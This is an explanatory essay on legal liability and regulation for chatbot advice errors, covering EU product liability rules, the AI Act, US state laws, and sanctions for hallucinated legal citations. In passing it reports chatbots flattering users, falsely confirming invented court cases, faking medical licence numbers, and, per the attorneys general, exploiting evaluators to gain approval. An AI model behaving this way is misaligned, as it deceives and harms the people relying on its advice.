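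Liability also depends on what a court compares the provider with. The Hangzhou court asked whether the service was as reliable as the market average, and the Georgia court gave weight to testimony that OpenAI led its industry. If no provider has adopted a precaution that would save more than it costs, every provider is negligent by Learned Hand's formula, but none is by the standard of the market average. Goldman has a related worry about the Georgia decision, which is that OpenAI will probably always meet the industry's standard because it is large enough to more or less set it, while a smaller company might not. If tests continue to reward guessing, the market average may also include a lot of avoidable guessing.

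The excuse is weaker still for sycophancy. Developers can measure and reduce it, and some assistants rarely agree with users undeservedly, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that any useful chatbot would have flattered Winters. The plaintiffs allege that the company chose this behaviour to keep people using the product. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, which helps them show that it could change a model's behaviour quickly. But Brooks's complaint dates the change in ChatGPT to May 2025, and Nelson died on the last day of that month. OpenAI had restored the earlier version by then, so these plaintiffs will also need evidence that the version Brooks and Nelson were using was too agreeable.

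## What regulators and professional rules require

Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 1,000 tenants that their landlord may keep their deposit. Most believe it and never learn that they lost money. If 20 find out and 2 of them sue, a court can compensate only those 2, and the company has little reason to change anything.

A rule set in advance works even if nobody discovers the mistake. A regulator could require the chatbot to link to the official page on deposits, and all 1,000 tenants would have a better chance of getting their money back. But whoever writes the rule has to guess which errors will matter, whereas a court deciding on damages has the facts of one actual error. The rule also burdens services that would have done no harm.

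Few rules set a standard for how often a chatbot's advice must be right. Most either make it easier to sue over wrong advice or restrict what a chatbot may call itself.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for harm from defective software without proving that its maker was careless. It applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs older products, and it left doubt about whether software is a product.

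A chatbot launched before that date comes under the new rules only after a substantial modification. Unless other safety law sets a different threshold, an update counts as substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and changes or increases the danger. A new model is probably a new product, but a small update to an old one may not be.

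The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open it. Under those recitals, the provider can't avoid liability by arguing that the software runs in the cloud or that the user paid nothing. For example, suppose someone in Lyon with worsening asthma asks a new chatbot in 2027 whether to go to hospital. The chatbot advises seeing a doctor within two days, and the delay causes a lasting injury. Neither argument would protect the provider.

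However, the recital that makes software a product also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, so the provider could argue that its advice was only information. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

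The asthma patient could reply that a newspaper only carries advice that a person wrote, while the chatbot's software produced the advice. That seems the better reading, because the recital counts AI systems as products and states that software can cause damage "through its execution". No court has decided this, since the directive doesn't yet apply to any product.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the person doesn't use for work. It also covers financial losses that follow from these, so the asthma patient could claim lost wages. But it excludes purely financial loss, so the tenants couldn't use it, and neither could a traveller who missed a flight because of a wrong visa rule. Much of the legal, tax and consumer advice that people ask for is therefore outside the directive.

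### What counts as a defect, and who has to prove it

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presents it, the uses the manufacturer could reasonably foresee and the needs of the people it is meant for. Under the recitals, a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. The recitals also say that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected harmful behaviour. Contract terms can't limit the liability, so a $100 cap would have no effect on the asthma patient's claim.

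It is harder to decide how much safety people may expect from a product widely known to make mistakes. The directive sets no acceptable error rate. If a chatbot missed one asthma emergency in 10,000, a court might find it as safe as anyone could expect, even though the patient in that emergency was hurt. The patient can't prove a defect merely by showing that a rival product is better. Liability is strict, so it doesn't depend on whether the provider was careless, but the provider doesn't have to pay for every wrong answer.

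Providers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. This defence should rarely work for hallucination and sycophancy, because both are so well documented. Member states may also restrict it.

The patient normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But if the claim is plausible, the court must order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its internal tests. The court presumes that the product was defective if the provider doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

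Another presumption may matter more for chatbots. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The recitals give the example of having to explain an AI system's inner workings. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence makes it 65% likely that the advice caused the injury. Many national courts require a higher probability, so the patient would ordinarily lose, but with the presumption the patient could win unless the provider rebutted it. The directive doesn't put a number on "likely".

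A court may still reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. That could bring back the user's duty to check, but fault should be easier to show in someone who ignored a clear instruction to call an ambulance than in someone who failed to verify a confident answer.

The directive also applies to deployers. A clinic that has a chatbot made and offers it under its own name counts as a manufacturer, and a court can hold it and the provider of a defective model liable for the whole loss. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developer supplies it outside commercial activity, but a business that builds it into a product isn't exempt.

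An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible. Counting from that point helps users who learn late that the advice was bad, though not those who never find out. The right to sue usually ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear.

### The AI Liability Directive

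The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have reduced the evidence that claimants needed, let courts demand evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree. Someone who loses money to bad tax advice therefore has to rely on contract law or on national rules about fault.

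Some politicians want the withdrawn AI liability law back. The Socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba calls the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replies that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kokalari's reply is weak for ordinary advice, because the act barely addresses whether a chatbot's answers are right.

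### What the AI Act requires of a chatbot

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy for their intended purpose, as its *Recital 74* explains. These systems include certain products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and sorting emergency patients. The category depends on the purpose that the provider intends, so a hospital's system for sorting emergency patients is high-risk, but a general-purpose chatbot usually isn't, even if someone describes the same symptoms to it.

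The European Union's accuracy rule will also take effect later than planned for hospitals. In 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, which include that rule, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the law and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

The main duty towards users of ordinary chatbots is to tell them they are dealing with a machine. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a commentary on the act, links this duty to the risk of impersonation or deceit. Telling users does little to protect them from bad advice, since people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues were just as influenced by flattery when they knew it came from an AI.

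Providers of general-purpose models must also document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Widespread false medical advice might count as such a risk, but the act sets no maximum error rate for it.

The act requires companies to support "AI literacy", but only among their staff and others who run AI systems for them. An airline, for example, has to consider whether its employees understand its support chatbot, but has no such duty to the passengers who rely on it.

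### Chatbots that claim to be doctors or therapists

American states already control who may practise medicine or therapy, and several have extended those controls to chatbots. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Illinois's 2025 law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy.

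A company that advertises an AI therapist in Illinois breaks the law, but this exemption still lets people there describe their depression to a general-purpose chatbot that isn't advertised as a therapist. The ban may remove some dangerous products, but it could also remove specialised ones with better safeguards and leave people who can't afford a therapist with the general-purpose chatbot.

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania used its ordinary medical licensing law to sue the company behind Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters, for the unlawful practice of medicine. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State asks a court to stop the practice. The statute doesn't require the state to show that any individual was injured, so the state can act on behalf of patients who never realised they had received bad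 advice.

A month later, a reporter for Spotlight PA, a local news organisation, tested five other sites: Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that characters on all five gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked. The reporter chose a ready-made character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create a doctor, so the test doesn't show how often users meet such claims without looking for them.

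Since January 2026, California law has prohibited AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Including a licence number makes such a claim look as though somebody has checked it.

All these rules mainly control how a chatbot presents itself, so an assistant that recommends a dangerous dose may still comply with them if it never claims to be a doctor.

### Medical devices and general information

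US federal law could require more, because medical devices must meet safety rules before they are sold. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on whether it is intended for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is exempt if it is unrelated to diagnosis or treatment.

Congress also exempted some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients.

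The problem, again, is that a provider can largely determine the intended use through its own statements. OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment warns users, but it also helps the company argue that ChatGPT provides general information and isn't a medical device. That argument is weaker when ChatGPT gives personal advice based on someone's symptoms and test results.

### What state attorneys general want

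In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about sycophantic and "delusional" outputs. *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, which counts 40 attorneys general, reports that they called such outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users. They warned that companies may already be liable under state laws that require them to warn users of risks and prohibit them from marketing defective products.

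The attorneys general describe sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, including by exploiting the people who evaluate it. Under this definition, sycophancy is caused by training on ratings, which regulators would find hard to confirm without seeing the training data.

PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) reports that the attorneys general's demands include testing for sycophancy before release, outside audits, recall procedures and direct notice to users who received harmful outputs. Direct notice is unusual because it would help people who don't know that anything went wrong. If a provider found that its model had been giving the wrong dose of a common medicine, withdrawing the model would protect only later users. To reach earlier ones, the provider could search stored conversations and write to everyone who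 received that answer.

Notifying affected users has drawbacks. The provider would have to search private medical conversations, and it couldn't reach people who had deleted their conversations or used the model through another company. Notification also works best for errors that are easy to define and search for, such as a wrong dose. It would be much harder to find everyone whose chatbot had wrongly encouraged them to leave a partner.

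The letter isn't legally binding, but attorneys general can sue under existing law, and several have since sued over OpenAI's safety claims. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes attorneys general suing under consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws.

California also bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law, *Civil Code section 1714.46* (passed as AB 316), took effect on 1 January 2026. It would rule out the argument the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

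AB 316 doesn't make the company liable, though. The company can still dispute causation or argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail". The bill is simple, but its power is limited, because a careful lawyer would avoid blaming the AI and argue instead that the company took reasonable care.

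### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have the clearest duty to check what a chatbot tells them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline, and the resulting brief cited decisions that didn't exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the chatbot had said yes. The judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed.

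Rules that predate language models already apply to lawyers who use them. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties of competence and honesty to their use of AI. Under the opinion, how much they must check depends on the tool and the task.

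Penalties vary widely:

| Case | Who filed the citations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) | Two lawyers | $5,000 fine |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* (California, 2025) | Two law firms | About $31,000 in costs |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (Alabama, 2025) | Three lawyers from a large firm | Public reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the state bar |
| *Kruse v. Karlen* (Missouri, 2024) | A man representing himself | $10,000 towards the other side's costs, and dismissal of the appeal |
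| *Harber v HMRC* (UK, 2023) | A woman representing herself | No penalty for the citations |

Making lawyers responsible for checking citations makes economic sense. If it takes five minutes to look up a case, a lawyer who charges $300 an hour can check 20 citations for $500, far less than a client could lose if the court throws out the claim. The lawyer also knows where to look. But looking up a case only confirms that it exists, and the lawyer still has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument.

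Even so, many lawyers don't check. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It listed about 120 decisions in late May 2025 and more than 500 by early November. Part of the rise probably reflects wider use of AI and closer attention from judges, and the database can't include inventions that nobody noticed. In *Lacey*, the retired judge handling the dispute found some of the false authorities persuasive until he looked them up.

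If trained professionals often skip a five-minute check even though skipping it risks their careers, expecting patients to verify every answer about their health is unrealistic.

A lawyer's failure to check also hurts the client. Rule 11 doesn't let a court fine a represented client for a lawyer's bad legal argument, but the client can still lose the case. Lawyers can also get into trouble by relying on a client's research. In the London case of *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), a solicitor relied on legal research the client had done with AI. Eighteen of the 45 cases they cited didn't exist. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer had depended on a client for legal research, and referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator.

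### People who represent themselves

Rule 11 also binds people without a lawyer, although judges may take their circumstances into account. The two cases in the table show how much the outcomes can differ. Jonathan Karlen, who lost the Missouri appeal, told the court that he had hired an online consultant who claimed to be a lawyer. Only 2 of the 24 cases cited in his brief were genuine. The court held Karlen responsible because he had signed it.

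Felicity Harber, who was appealing against a tax penalty, gave the tribunal nine invented decisions. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known they were false or how to check them on a legal website. It rejected her appeal on its merits but didn't punish her for the citations. It also pointed out that invented cases waste other people's time and public money.

Official guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in December 2023, recognises that a chatbot may be the only help some litigants have and that they can seldom verify what it tells them. Leniency is fair to these people, but the opponent, who may not have a lawyer either, then has to spend time looking for cases that don't exist. A court could avoid some of this by requiring everyone to attach a copy of each decision they cite, because someone who couldn't find a copy of an invented case would discover the problem before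 filing. This would take little effort, but it wouldn't help a litigant judge whether a real case supports their argument.

### Testing with real users before release

Bean and colleagues, who ran the Oxford trial, recommend testing health chatbots with real users before release. Such tests have an advantage over complaints and lawsuits because the testers already know the right course of action and can count mistakes that users would never notice.

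Testers should record what people decide to do after the conversation. Tests that measure only whether people are satisfied may reward sycophancy, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

A large provider could easily afford a trial like the Oxford one. The 1,298 participants received £2.25 each, or under £3,000 in total, though doctors' time, staff and recruitment cost more. A trial would be a heavier burden for a small company, especially if every update required a new one. Providers could pay a fee for an independent body to choose the scenarios and run the trials. Users would still bear some of the cost through prices, but companies would have less opportunity to design easy tests or train their models on the answers.

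Simulated users would be cheaper than real ones, but they didn't predict the Oxford result. A regulator would need evidence that newer simulations are more realistic before accepting them as a substitute.

An absolute pass mark, such as 80% of participants choosing the right course of action, might exclude a chatbot that was much better than anything people have now. Only about 43% of all responses in the Oxford trial were right, including those from people who used their ordinary sources.

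Comparing a chatbot with ordinary sources is more sensible, but the result depends on the outcome measured and the size of the trial. If the rule were that a chatbot mustn't be significantly worse than ordinary sources, the three Oxford models would pass on helping people choose what to do but fail on helping them name a relevant condition. Such a rule also favours small trials, which are less likely to find a significant difference even when one exists.

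A stricter rule would make the provider show that its chatbot is at most 5 percentage points worse than ordinary sources. With 600 responses in each group and a success rate of about 43%, the margin of error on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57 / 600) ≈ 5.6 percentage points

Even if the two groups did equally well in the trial, the provider couldn't rule out a 5-point deficit. It would need about 750 responses in each group to do that, and more to be reasonably sure of passing if its chatbot really is as good. The calculation treats every response as independent, which is optimistic when one person gives two responses.

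Detecting rare errors requires far larger trials. Testers would need roughly 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot raises the rate of a disastrous decision from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. For errors this rare, it is more practical to test the model directly on many dangerous cases and monitor it after release, and to use trials with people for common failures such as leaving out symptoms.

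An average can also hide harm to the users most at risk. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of right decisions by 5 percentage points for nine users in ten and lowers it by 20 points for the tenth. The average rises by 2.5 points, so the chatbot would pass a test based on the average. To detect this harm, a regulator would have to require separate results for people with little education, limited English or several illnesses, with enough participants in each group for a reliable result.

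Those people are harder to recruit because online panels favour people who are comfortable with computers and can read the instructions. Testers would have to work through clinics, libraries and community groups, in several languages. The comparison should also reflect what each group would otherwise do. A chatbot that is worse than the National Health Service's website might still be better than the advice available to someone who can't read that website, but a single pass mark would keep it from everyone, including that person.
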